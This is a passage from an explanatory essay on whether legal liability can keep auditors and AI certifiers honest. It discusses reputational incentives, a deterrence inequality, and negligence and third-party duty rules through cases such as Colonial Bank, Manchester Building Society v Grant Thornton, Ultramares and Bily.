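# Can the threat of being sued keep AI auditors and certifiers honest?

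## How could liability stop a certifier from approving an unsafe AI system?

Auditors and certifiers are outside bodies that examine what a company has made or reported and then state whether it meets a standard. An accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's accounts, a testing laboratory checks a kettle or a pacemaker against safety rules, and a classification society inspects a ship. In recent years, similar bodies have begun to assess AI systems. If one of them declares an AI system trustworthy and the system then does harm, a court might make the certifier pay part of the damages. The prospect of paying might make the certifier more careful before approving a system.

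People rely on certifiers because they cannot check for themselves. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) traces the role to financial markets, where investors know much less about a company than its managers do. The gap is at least as wide with AI. A bank that buys a model to score loan applicants cannot easily tell whether it discriminates, and a rejected applicant has even less information. Developers could publish more, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An outsider who can see the confidential material and report on it honestly is therefore very useful to everyone else.

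The company under examination usually picks and pays the certifier, so a certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Several kinds of organisation now assess AI systems. The large accounting firms sell AI audits, with PwC reportedly furthest along. Small specialist firms compete with them. ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audits algorithms for companies and regulators, and BABL AI carries out the bias audits that New York City requires for some hiring software. Accredited product-testing bodies are also entering the market. EU member states designate "notified bodies" to check products against safety law, and Langenbucher names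 the German testing group TÜV and the French national laboratory LNE as likely candidates to do this under the EU's AI Act.

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are research organisations that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their staff helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did an employee of UL Solutions, an old American product-safety company. Governments also run institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models at public expense but does not certify them as safe.

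Much of this work still falls far short of a financial audit. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors private access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms few outsiders see, and it can influence what they examine, when they examine it and what they publish. These limits matter because a certifier can be held liable only for problems it had a chance to find.

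### The gatekeeper and its good name

Legal scholars call a private party a gatekeeper if it can block misconduct by withholding an approval that its client needs. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct, but who might be able to prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire workers without legal status.

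The usual argument is that a certifier will behave better than its client because it has less to gain from misconduct and more to lose. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200 million by releasing a model before its competitors, and the certifier's fee is $1 million. The certifier also has forty other clients, who pay for its certificates because buyers believe them. If it passes a dangerous model and the truth comes out, it could lose the income from all forty for the sake of one fee. The value of that future business is its reputational capital. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* calls auditors, analysts and lawyers "reputational intermediaries" because they use their own reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot easily verify. Coffee was writing after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company whose accounts had hidden much of its debt.

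A certifier also needs the power to block a release. Where the law requires a certificate before a product goes on sale, a refusal stops the client, at least until it finds another certifier. Where certification is optional, a developer can release its system without a certificate and lose only the trust the certificate would have earned.

If these conditions always held, reputation would mostly keep auditors honest, and some scholars have argued that auditors need no liability to outsiders at all. Partnoy found this odd in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001). Securities law exists because few people trust a company's concern for its reputation to keep it honest when it sells shares, and he asked why concern for their own reputations should be enough to keep the company's bankers and accountants honest.

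Concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep a certifier honest. A certifier with one very large client may value that client's fees above its standing with everyone else, especially if the client also buys consulting from it. This is a serious problem in frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers, so an evaluator that specialises in their models cannot spread its income over hundreds of customers as an accounting firm can.

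Reputation also depends on other people finding out about bad approvals. A bridge collapse leaves little doubt that the inspection failed, but a hiring tool that unfairly rejects one applicant in ten may go unnoticed, along with the firm that approved it. Even after a visible failure, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the certifier was careless, unlucky or deceived.

New firms also have little reputation to lose. Langenbucher observes that specialist AI auditors do not yet have the reputation of the established firms. A partner close to retirement, or a firm close to bankruptcy, may also care little about business five years away. A firm's interests can differ from those of its people, since a partner's career may depend on one client while the whole firm bears the damage to its reputation.

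If the law makes a certificate compulsory, clients must buy one whether or not anybody believes it. Partnoy calls this a regulatory licence, a valuable right that regulation creates, and argues that a certifier that holds one loses little by letting its reputation decline. A legal requirement therefore gives the certifier the power to block an unsafe product, but also guarantees it some customers even if it never uses that power.

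### When a refusal is worth more than the fee

Liability comes in as a second cost of approving a bad system. Partnoy complained that much of the scholarship had skipped over a simple point: a rational gatekeeper weighs the short-term gain from an inaccurate certificate against the long-term loss of reputation. With legal damages added to the costs, the certifier will refuse a wrongful approval (one that a careful and honest certifier would not have given) when

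*G* < *p* × *D* + *R*

Here *G* is what the certifier gains by approving, *p* is the chance that it ends up liable, *D* is the amount it would then pay, and *R* is the loss of reputation it expects. *G* includes both the fee and the future work that an accommodating certifier can hope to get from this client and from others who hear about it.

Suppose a certifier would gain $1 million by passing a system it should fail, but would then face a 5% chance of having to pay $30 million. The expected cost is 0.05 × $30 million, or $1.5 million. This exceeds the gain, so a certifier that cares only about money would refuse, even if it had no reputation to lose. If the chance of liability falls to 3%, the expected cost is only $900,000, and the certifier profits from approving the system unless it also expects to lose more than $100,000 from damage to its reputation. Without any reputational loss,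 the break-even chance of liability is one in thirty, or about 3.3%.

The 5% is the product of three chances. These might be a 50% chance that the flaw causes harm and someone traces the harm to it, a 40% chance that a victim then can and does bring a claim, and a 25% chance that the claim succeeds. If any of these is zero, for example because the law gives victims no right to sue the certifier, the threat of damages won't deter the certifier, however large the harm. *D* is also limited, because a certifier cannot pay more than its assets and insurance.

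*R* and *p* are linked. A lawsuit can force a certifier to hand over its working papers, and news coverage can then reveal a bad audit to investors and customers who would never have learned of it. Partnoy notes that even scholars who favoured gatekeeper liability did so mainly because it makes a gatekeeper's reputation work as a constraint. A modest damages award might therefore deter bad audits more than its size suggests.

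The condition also helps explain how standards can fall across a whole profession. Coffee argues that during the 1990s the expected cost of liability for going along with a client's managers fell while the benefits of doing so rose, and that more companies restated or managed their earnings as a result. His account fits the inequality well, but both sides moved at once, so evidence from that decade cannot separate the effect of weaker liability from the effect of the extra money.

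Certifiers don't need to do this calculation before each decision, but the argument assumes that whoever signs the certificate feels the cost. If the firm pays the damages years later, after the responsible partner has collected a bonus for keeping the client, the inequality may hold for the firm but not for the partner.

### The kinds of liability

A certifier can get into legal trouble by several routes, and they differ in who can act against it and what they must prove.

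The client can sue for breach of contract if the certifier did not do the work it promised. This is of little use when the client wanted the false certificate, because, as Langenbucher remarks, it may prefer to spare its accomplice. People outside the contract, such as investors, users and bystanders, will often have to sue for negligence. They must show that the certifier owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused their loss.

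Under strict liability, a certifier must pay if the claimant shows harm and a link to the certifier, even if the certifier did everything a sensible tester would do. American securities law comes close to this for underwriters, the banks that bring new shares to market, and some scholars have proposed going further for other gatekeepers. Fraud claims require the most proof of fault, since the claimant must generally show that the certifier knew its statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

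A regulator may also fine a certifier or withdraw its licence without waiting for a victim to sue. Prosecutors may bring criminal charges, as they did in the United States against Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and individuals who are convicted can go to prison. For a small firm, losing its licence may be a worse threat than damages, because that would end all its future income, which insurance cannot replace.

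### Passing a bad system and failing to look

Two kinds of failure can lead a certifier to approve a system wrongfully. It may know that the system does not meet the standard and pass it anyway, or it may believe the system is sound but have tested too little to know.

The $1 million example describes a dishonest certifier, which already has a bad result and decides whether to hide it. A careless certifier makes its choice earlier, when it plans the work. If an extra month of testing cost $400,000 and reduced the chance of paying $30 million in damages from 5% to 3%, it would save $600,000 in expected damages and be worth doing. If it reduced the chance only to 4%, it would save $300,000, and a certifier that thought only of liability would skip it. Negligence law changes this calculation because a certifier that meets the required standard of care should owe nothing even if the system later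 fails. That gives it a strong reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it.

If the law punished only fraud, certifiers would have a reason to test less. A certifier that tests thoroughly and finds a dangerous flaw must either refuse the certificate or lie. One that barely tests avoids this choice, and with few test results as evidence, a claimant will struggle to prove that it knew of a flaw. Liability for carelessness removes this incentive, at least when a court can work out what a careful certifier would have done.

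Some wrong approvals involve neither failure. Partnoy describes how managers at Aurora Foods allegedly fooled their auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers by disabling the accounting software and keeping another set of books. Finding the fraud would have been very expensive for any auditor, so he saw little social value in arguing afterwards about who should have caught it. AI auditors are more vulnerable to this kind of deception than accountants. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and the auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level. They say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The threat of damages can't make a certifier run a test that doesn't exist, but a large enough threat may persuade it to turn the job down.

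The threat of liability may also lead a certifier to promise less. According to *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), one recognised flaw of the strategy is that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing their clients' wrongdoing. Partnoy saw this in law firms that spent "untold hours" on investigation and then gave extraordinarily narrow opinions. An AI evaluator could do the same by certifying only that one version of a model passed a specific list of tests on a given day. Such a narrow certificate would sometimes be honest, since a model can change within weeks and the old result may no longer apply. But a buyer would learn very little from it about whether the system is safe to use.

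## What must a client prove to win against a careless auditor?

The client has the most direct claim against a careless auditor. If the client has failed, the liquidator or receiver who takes over its affairs can bring the claim instead. As in any negligence case, the claimant must prove that the auditor owed the client a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused a loss, and that the law allows recovery of that loss. Careless work usually breaks the audit contract too, so claimants often sue for both negligence and breach of contract.

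Audit firms rarely lose lawsuits over careless audits. Deitch and Skibell's *Potential Auditor Liability in the Wake of Colonial Bancgroup* describes one exception, in which a federal court held PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) liable for its audits of Colonial Bank of Alabama. The case shows what makes a claim strong, and that even a strong claim can easily fail.

### The fraud at Colonial Bank

Colonial made short-term loans to mortgage companies, which used the money to make home loans, sold those loans to investors such as Freddie Mac, and repaid Colonial from the proceeds. Its biggest customer for these short-term loans was Taylor, Bean & Whitaker. Between 2002 and 2009, several Colonial employees helped the company hide its failure to repay, and the fraud grew to $2.3 billion. According to *Dissent from Settlement with PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP for Accounting Malpractice at Colonial Bank*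 (Gruenberg, 2019), hundreds of millions of dollars of assets on Colonial's books did not exist, belonged to someone else or were worthless. Gruenberg sat on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits.

PwC's audit of Colonial's parent company covered the bank, and Crowe Horwath carried out internal audits. Neither firm found the fraud. After the FBI raided the bank in August 2009, Alabama's regulators closed it and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC and the parent company each sued both firms.

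PwC did not dispute that it owed the bank and its parent a duty of care. Clients seldom have difficulty proving this duty, but investors and lenders who have no contract with the auditor often fail to prove it.

### The standard of care

Courts usually decide whether an auditor was careless by comparing its work with professional auditing standards, which expert witnesses explain. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing. Both sets of standards require the auditor to work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, gather enough evidence about those areas, and treat management's explanations with professional scepticism. Following the standards gives an auditor a good defence, though not always a complete one, and an auditor that ignored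 them will struggle to defend itself. AI auditing has no equally settled standards.

Under these standards, an auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could change the decisions of people who use the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Checking everything would cost far more than most companies would pay, so an auditor might check 60 invoices out of 60,000. It also has to judge estimates, such as how many borrowers will default, and forged documents can fool it, especially when several employees tell the same story. An auditor that does its job properly can therefore owe nothing even if it approves accounts that turn out to be false.

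Many people nonetheless think a clean audit opinion means there is no fraud. Accountants call the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an audit covers the *expectation gap*. Some of the gap is misunderstanding, but the standards may also require too little. And auditors may do less than the standards require, which is the only one of these three causes that clearly amounts to negligence.

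PwC relied on this gap in its defence in the Colonial case. It argued that a court could not make it the insurer of a fraud that banking regulators had also missed, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge finds PwC liable to FDIC only the FDIC over Colonial fraud*. The argument had some force. Legal Newsline's *PwC lawsuit tests whether auditors must guarantee against fraud* reported that a third accounting firm had missed the fraud too, even though Colonial had hired it for a forensic audit after growing suspicious of Taylor Bean.

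### How hard PwC had looked

Judge Barbara Rothstein heard the case without a jury and ruled in December 2017. She found that PwC had not designed its audits to detect fraud and had not gathered enough evidence about the transactions that concealed the fraud. She did not hold that the firm had an absolute duty to find it. PwC's witnesses accepted at trial that the firm had to design its audits to detect fraud. In an earlier lawsuit by Taylor Bean's trustee, PwC's partners, managers and staff had repeatedly admitted that they had not done so.

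Deitch and Skibell give damaging details of PwC's audit. Colonial was supposed to hold the loan documents until it received its money, but PwC never physically inspected them. It checked whether the numbers in two management reports matched, and it relied on what Taylor Bean said about the underlying assets. The judge compared this to "asking the fox to report on the condition of the hen house". The auditors also missed warning signs such as transaction dates that made no sense. One auditor said that understanding certain transactions was "above his paygrade". PwC had a college intern evaluate those transactions, which made up a $589 million asset, and the intern decided that nobody needed to inspect the collateral.

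*Professional liability* (2018), by the international accountancy body ACCA, stresses that the court found PwC negligent even though Colonial Bank's staff had misled its auditors. But PwC had skipped an ordinary check, so we can learn little from the ruling about how a court would treat an auditor that plans a proper search and is still deceived. At Aurora Foods, by contrast, managers kept a second set of books, and Partnoy thought finding the fraud would have cost any auditor too much. Compliance Week thought the Colonial ruling's effect on the wider duty to find fraud was unclear.

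### Causation and the size of the loss

A client must also show that a careful audit would have prevented at least some of its loss. PwC argued that the fraudsters would have forged any loan documents it asked for. The judge answered that nobody could know this, but one of the main fraudsters had testified that a request for even ten files would have ended the scheme. Few claimants can expect such evidence, and without it a court has to guess how a criminal would have responded to a careful audit.

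The timing of the losses also matters. If a proper audit would have exposed a fraud in its third year, the auditor did not cause the losses of the first two years. Accounting Today's *PwC ordered to pay $625M in damages over bank's audit* reports that the judge found PwC's audits deficient for 2003 to 2005 and for 2008.

The amount at stake shrank at each stage. The FDIC (2019) estimated that the bank's failure cost the agency's insurance fund $2.958 billion. The judge ruled that PwC could not have foreseen a related breach by Bank of America, which held assets for Colonial, and this reduced potential damages to about $1.4 billion. In July 2018 she awarded $625 million. PwC settled for $335 million in March 2019, avoiding an appeal that might have overturned or reduced the award (American Banker, *PwC reaches $335M settlement on audit of failed bank, admits no guilt*). Crowe Horwath had already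 settled for $60 million. Together the two firms paid about 13% of the insurance fund's loss.

These were still very large payments for careless work. But PwC paid in 2019 for audits that went wrong as early as 2003, and some of the people responsible may well have retired or moved on before it paid. The settlement also contained no written admission of liability, so Gruenberg voted against it.

### Losses outside the purpose of the work

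A court may not make an auditor pay for all of a loss that its mistake led to. Suppose a company buys a warehouse because careless auditors overstated the company's profits, and the warehouse burns down. The company would not have bought the warehouse if the auditors had reported its profits correctly. But companies don't commission audits to guard against fire, and the fire would have done the same damage if the profits had been as high as the auditors reported.

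English law deals with this by looking at the purpose of the professional's duty. The leading example for accountants is the UK Supreme Court's *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* (2021). The society, a small mutual lender, wanted to offer lifetime mortgages at fixed rates. To protect against changes in its borrowing costs, it entered into long-term interest rate swaps, paying a fixed rate and receiving a variable one. The swaps' market value could move sharply. From 2006 its auditor, Grant Thornton, wrongly advised that a method called hedge accounting would keep those movements from making its accounts volatile.

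Interest rates fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and the swaps took on a large negative value. Grant Thornton discovered its error in 2013. The corrected accounts showed that the society had less capital than its regulators required, so it closed the swaps early at a cost of more than £32 million. Two lower courts held that this cost fell outside the auditor's duty.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The majority asked what risk the advice was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk. The society had asked whether it could use hedge accounting to run its planned business within the rules on capital. It could not, and it lost money as a result, so Grant Thornton was liable. The court also described a useful check, which is to ask whether the client would have suffered the same loss if the advice had been correct. The warehouse, for example, would still have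 burned down. Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result, reasoned that if the hedge had been effective, as Grant Thornton said it was, the society would not have suffered its loss.

Lord Burrows saw the purpose test as a way to divide the risk of loss fairly between the parties. It ties liability to the job the professional agreed to do, which also makes potential damages easier to estimate before setting a fee. But it weakens deterrence, because auditors don't have to pay for some losses that careful work would have prevented. A certifier hired only to check a model for bias might owe its client nothing for a security breach, even if the client would never have released the model without the certificate.

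### A client that was also careless

The Supreme Court then halved the damages because the society had also been careless, mismatching its swaps and mortgages in what the court called an overly ambitious use of its business model. City AM's *Supreme Court rules Grant Thornton owes Manchester Building Society £13.4m* puts the final award at £13.4 million. This is less than half of £32 million, so some other deduction must have applied as well.

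Contributory negligence, which reduces damages when the client is also at fault, gives both sides a reason to be careful. A client that knew its auditor would cover every loss could take more risks. But the reduction also weakens the threat to the auditor. In the earlier example, a one-in-thirty chance of liability was enough to cancel the gain from a wrongful approval. If the client's fault halves the damages, the chance has to rise to one in fifteen.

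### When the client committed the fraud

A client can lose its whole claim if its own managers were dishonest. The law generally treats what managers do and know in the course of business as the company's own acts and knowledge, so if they fake the accounts, the company is treated as having faked them. If the company then sues the auditor for failing to notice, the auditor can argue that a wrongdoer cannot recover losses caused by its own wrong. Lawyers call this defence *in pari delicto*, Latin for "in equal fault". It can also defeat a liquidator or trustee who took no part in the fraud, because that person is bringing the company's claim.

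New York applies the rule strictly. In *Kirschner v KPMG LLP*, Read (2010) wrote for a four-to-three majority of the state's highest court, which had two cases before it. One concerned Refco, a brokerage whose chief executive had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debt. Refco sold shares to the public in August 2005 and collapsed two months later. A trustee acting for its unpaid creditors sued its accountants, bankers and lawyers. In the other case, shareholders of the insurer AIG sued PwC on the company's behalf, claiming that PwC had carelessly missed fraud by AIG's senior officers.

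The majority kept only a narrow exception, for managers who had "totally abandoned" the company's interests, for example by stealing from it. Fraud that helps a company survive or raise money doesn't qualify, even if its discovery later ruins the company. Managers usually falsify accounts to make a company look healthier, so the defence covers much of the fraud that people hope auditors will catch.

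Read argued that courts should not settle disputes between wrongdoers, and that owners choose their managers more carefully if they bear the losses from those managers' dishonesty. She wrote that Refco's creditors may have been innocent, but so were many of the people at the accounting firms who would end up paying. She also doubted that more liability would deter much, because auditors already faced large claims from investors. PwC had paid AIG's shareholders $97.5 million in a separate securities case.

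Judge Ciparick, in dissent, thought the majority had effectively made auditors immune whenever an insider commits fraud. She quoted the legal scholar Pritchard's warning that auditors might neglect to look for fraud if they would not be liable for missing it. She also disputed that an insolvent company benefits from staying in business, since it may only take on more debt.

Neither side offered data on how auditors respond. The majority's examples show that auditors of listed companies face other lawsuits, but that is less reassuring for a private company whose shares nobody trades. Its creditors may have no realistic way to recover money from the auditor except through the company's own claim.

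Other states treat the defence differently. New Jersey lets innocent shareholders recover from a negligent auditor and leaves the court to divide the blame. The auditor can still use the defence against shareholders who joined in the fraud, should have known of it, or held enough shares to oversee the company. Pennsylvania lets a negligent auditor use the defence, but not an auditor that colluded with management. Pennsylvania's rule punishes collusion but does little to make an honest auditor more thorough.

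The same defence decided who could recover in the Colonial case. Judge Rothstein rejected the parent company's claim because of the employees' fraud, and Legal Newsline adds that their interference with the audits also counted against it. But she let the FDIC recover, reasoning that a receiver does not choose to take over a failed bank's legal position and that barring its claim would not serve the purpose of the rule. She was applying Alabama law, and Deitch and Skibell suggest that the result might have been different in New York. An auditor's liability for the same careless work could therefore range from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on the state.

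### Caps and disclaimers

An auditor can also limit its liability by including a cap or a disclaimer in the engagement contract. A cap sets the most the auditor can have to pay, often a fixed sum or a multiple of its fee. A disclaimer states what the auditor has not checked or does not accept responsibility for. Both are common in consulting and other voluntary engagements.

Defenders of caps usually argue that a single mistake can cause losses far larger than the fee and even the firm's total assets. A known maximum liability makes insurance easier to buy, and a client that wants more protection can pay for it. But if a cap reduced the $30 million in the earlier example to $5 million, the chance of liability needed to deter a wrongful approval would rise from one in thirty to one in five. A client that wants a lenient auditor may happily accept the cap, since much of the harm could fall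 on other people.

Lawmakers are warier of such terms in compulsory audits. The UK's Companies Act 2006 generally voids terms that excuse an auditor's negligence. It lets shareholders approve a limit for one financial year at a time, but the limit cannot reduce the auditor's liability below what is fair and reasonable. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not consider an auditor independent if the client has agreed to protect the auditor from the cost of its own negligence.

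Disclaimers are easier to justify when they accurately describe the work. A statement that the auditor tested only the American subsidiary helps readers who might otherwise assume it had tested the whole group. It also lowers the auditor's risk, since a client will find it hard to claim for failures in work it never ordered. A broad disclaimer that withdraws most of the assurance the headline opinion seems to offer is harder to defend.

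### Why securities fraud claims are harder

Investors in listed companies often sue under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main US federal law against securities fraud, which requires them to prove more than carelessness. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a small brokerage sued its auditor for failing to expose the firm's president, who had defrauded them. The US Supreme Court held that they had to prove an intent to deceive. Lower courts generally accept recklessness too, meaning a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the auditor must have known, or all but known, of the danger.

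Since 1995, federal law has also required investors to set out in their complaint specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, usually before they can demand the auditor's internal documents. Without those documents, they would be unlikely to know, for example, that an intern had evaluated a $589 million asset.

Private investors also cannot sue someone under section 10(b) merely for aiding and abetting another person's securities fraud. The Supreme Court decided this in *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), mainly because the statute does not mention aiding and abetting. It also worried that such claims would push professionals to settle weak cases and make them reluctant to work for new or small companies. An auditor that knowingly signs a false opinion can still be liable for its own statement. If an accountant quietly helps a client plan a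 deceptive deal, investors usually cannot sue the accountant under section 10(b), though the SEC can.

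## Can investors and lenders who relied on an audit sue the auditor?

A bank that lends because of a clean audit opinion has no contract with the auditor. It can seldom sue under Section 10(b), because an ordinary bank loan is not usually a security. To recover from a careless auditor, the bank normally has to show that the auditor owed it a duty of care.

This is difficult because the bank has suffered *pure economic loss*, financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. Courts protect third parties much more readily from physical harm. If a captain carelessly rams the only bridge to an island, the bridge's owner can sue for the repairs, but the island's hotels usually cannot recover the bookings they lose while the bridge is closed. The physical damage is limited to the bridge, while the financial loss spreads to the hotels, their suppliers and the suppliers'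 staff. Part of that loss is also somebody else's gain, since some tourists will book rooms on the mainland instead. Audits raise both problems, because a company can show its accounts to anyone, and an investor who pays too much for shares enriches whoever sold them.

### The rubber importer's balance sheet

The classic American case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931). In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on borrowed money. It showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors, and supplied 32 numbered copies, but nobody told the firm who would receive them. One went to Ultramares, a finance company that would not lend without a certified balance sheet. Stern went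 bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

The audit had been poor. One of Stern's employees added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger in his own handwriting. A junior auditor included the figure in his total, planning to check it later, but the evidence suggested that nobody did. The 17 invoices behind it had no shipping or order numbers. The auditors also found $303,863 of errors in an inventory of $347,219, and learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks.

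Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that a jury could call this negligent, but he threw out the negligence verdict because Touche had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. If accountants owed such a duty, he reasoned, a "thoughtless slip or blunder" could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Cardozo contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which the same court had made public weighers repay a buyer of beans who had relied on their inaccurate certificate. The weighers had sent the buyer a copy, knowing the buyer would pay according to the weight they stated, whereas Ultramares was one of many who might have read Stern's balance sheet. He also feared that a wider duty would soon reach title insurers and lawyers who gave opinions on bonds. He thought such a large change should come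 from the legislature.

Ultramares was a single lender with a definite loss, which was less than a fifth of the net worth that Touche had certified. But Cardozo had to choose a rule for all audits, and the other 31 copies might have reached other lenders.

The court did order a new trial on Ultramares's fraud claim. Touche had certified as a fact that the balance sheet matched the books. If it had not checked, it was claiming knowledge it did not have, and the court counted that as fraud even if Touche believed the statement. Very careless work could also be evidence that an auditor did not genuinely believe its own opinion. Even under this narrow rule, third parties can therefore sue a certifier that signs without checking, though they have much more trouble suing one that checks badly.

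### Four ways to decide who may sue

New York set out its modern test in the New York Court of Appeals' *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co* (1985). A third party can sue an accountant for negligence only if

1. the accountant knew that the client would use the accounts for a particular purpose,
2. a party known to the accountant was meant to rely on them for that purpose, and
3. the accountant did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance.

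Lawyers call this the near-privity test, privity being the relationship between the parties to a contract. The court applied it to two lenders. Credit Alliance asked a borrower for audited accounts and lent money after reading them. It lost because it did not claim any direct dealings with the auditor, Arthur Andersen. European American Bank's claim could go ahead because the bank had met its borrower's auditors throughout the loan to discuss the borrower's inventory and unpaid bills.

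The third condition can be hard to meet. In *Security Pacific Business Credit Inc v Peat Marwick Main and Co* (1992), the New York Court of Appeals held that an unsolicited phone call from a lender to the auditor was not enough. Judge Hancock, dissenting, thought the decision had created one of the most forbidding barriers to accountants' liability in the country. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992), the California Supreme Court majority questioned why linking conduct should be necessary if the auditor already knows who will rely on its work. The condition also gives auditors a reason to avoid meeting their clients' lenders, although such meetings might reveal errors.

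A second test comes from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts may choose to adopt, written by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 552, an auditor owes a duty to a limited group of people if it intends its information to guide them, or knows that its client will pass the information to them. They must also have relied on the information in the transaction the auditor had in mind, or in a very similar one.

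In the Restatement's examples, if a client says that it needs an audit to borrow $50,000, the auditor may be liable to the eventual lender even if nobody has named that lender. If the auditor takes the job on the understanding that only one bank will see the report, it is not liable to other lenders. An auditor is also not liable to a bank that relies on a routine annual audit done for no particular purpose. The California court approved of the rule because it gives auditors notice of the risk. An auditor that knows a report will support a $10 million investment can charge more, do more work or turn the job down.

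The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983) went much further. The Rosenblums had acquired shares in Giant, a company whose audited accounts proved to be fraudulent. The court held that an auditor owes a duty to everyone it should reasonably expect to receive the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose, if they rely on the accounts for that purpose. It hoped this would make audits more thorough, and that the client and its shareholders or customers would bear much of the cost.

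Even under this rule, an investor who got the accounts from a stockbroker instead of the company could not normally sue. The California Supreme Court saw no principle behind this limit, because both kinds of investor are equally foreseeable and the auditor does not control who sends them the accounts.

In English law, whether investors can sue an auditor depends partly on why the auditor made its report. Caparo bought shares in the electrical company Fidelity, took it over, and then sued the auditor, alleging that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had really made a loss. In *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, even though Caparo was already a shareholder when it bought more shares. The judges reasoned that the law requires company audits so that shareholders as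 a body can oversee the managers, not to help individuals choose investments.

Under *Caparo*, an auditor may owe a duty to a third party if it knows that the person, or an identifiable class that includes them, will probably rely on its statement in a particular kind of transaction. The court must also think it fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. The UK Supreme Court developed this concern with the purpose of an auditor's work when it decided how much Grant Thornton owed Manchester Building Society.

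### One set of accounts, three readers

Suppose a toolmaker tells its auditor that it will use the audited accounts to borrow $5 million from North Bank and $2 million from a lender it hasn't chosen yet. The auditor discusses the toolmaker's inventory with North Bank, then carelessly approves accounts that hide the company's insolvency. Both lenders make the loans. The toolmaker also sends the accounts to an investor, who buys $10 million of its shares from an existing shareholder. The company collapses, and the lenders and the investor lose everything they put in.

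| Test | North Bank | Second lender | Share buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-privity | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |
| Section 552 | Can sue | Can sue | Cannot sue |
| Reasonable foreseeability (*Rosenblum*) | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue |
| Purpose (*Caparo*) | Can sue | Perhaps | Cannot sue |

These answers can depend on small facts. If North Bank had never spoken to the auditor, it would probably lose in New York. If the toolmaker had not mentioned the second loan, the second lender would lose under section 552. The auditor's mistake would be just as bad in both cases. An auditor worried about liability may prefer not to ask how its client will use the accounts.

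A test that lets more people sue also creates a stronger deterrent. Suppose the client doesn't sue, and the auditor stands to gain $1 million from a wrongful approval and doesn't care about its reputation. If only North Bank can sue, the auditor will refuse only if its chance of having to pay exceeds 20%. That threshold drops to about 14% if both lenders can sue, and to about 6% if the share buyer can sue as well.

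### Which test American courts use

U.S. courts use different tests, but section 552 has the most support. The California Supreme Court counted at least 17 state and federal decisions that had endorsed it by 1992. At least nine states required privity or something close to it, four of them by statute, and only New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi had adopted foreseeability. Massachusetts later refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an audit report, in an opinion that *B. Economic Harm* reproduces. A newer Restatement on economic harm, from 2020, keeps the limited-group approach.

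New Jersey has since abandoned its rule. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *The Privity Law* (1995), a third party generally must show that the auditor knew who it was, knew which transaction it planned and knew that it intended to rely on the audit. The auditor must also have expressed directly to the third party that it understood this. A bank can sue if the auditor acknowledged the bank's reliance in writing. The New Jersey Supreme Court has read the statute strictly. According to Gibbons Law Alert, the court overturned a ruling that an auditor could be liable if it learned of the third party's reliance at any point during its work.

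### The case for a narrow duty

*Bily* contains the fullest debate over these rules. Arthur Young audited Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. It approved Osborne's 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. The investors' expert found over 40 faults in the audit and calculated that Osborne had lost more than $3 million. One of Arthur Young's senior auditors had found $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning the board about weak accounting controls, but his superiors did not warn it. Osborne went bankrupt in September 1983. A jury rejected the investors' claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but awarded them about $4.3 million for professional negligence.

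The California Supreme Court reversed the award by five votes to two. It held that only a client can sue over carelessness in the audit itself. Third parties within the limited group described in section 552 can sue over a careless misstatement in the audit report, and victims of fraud have wider rights.

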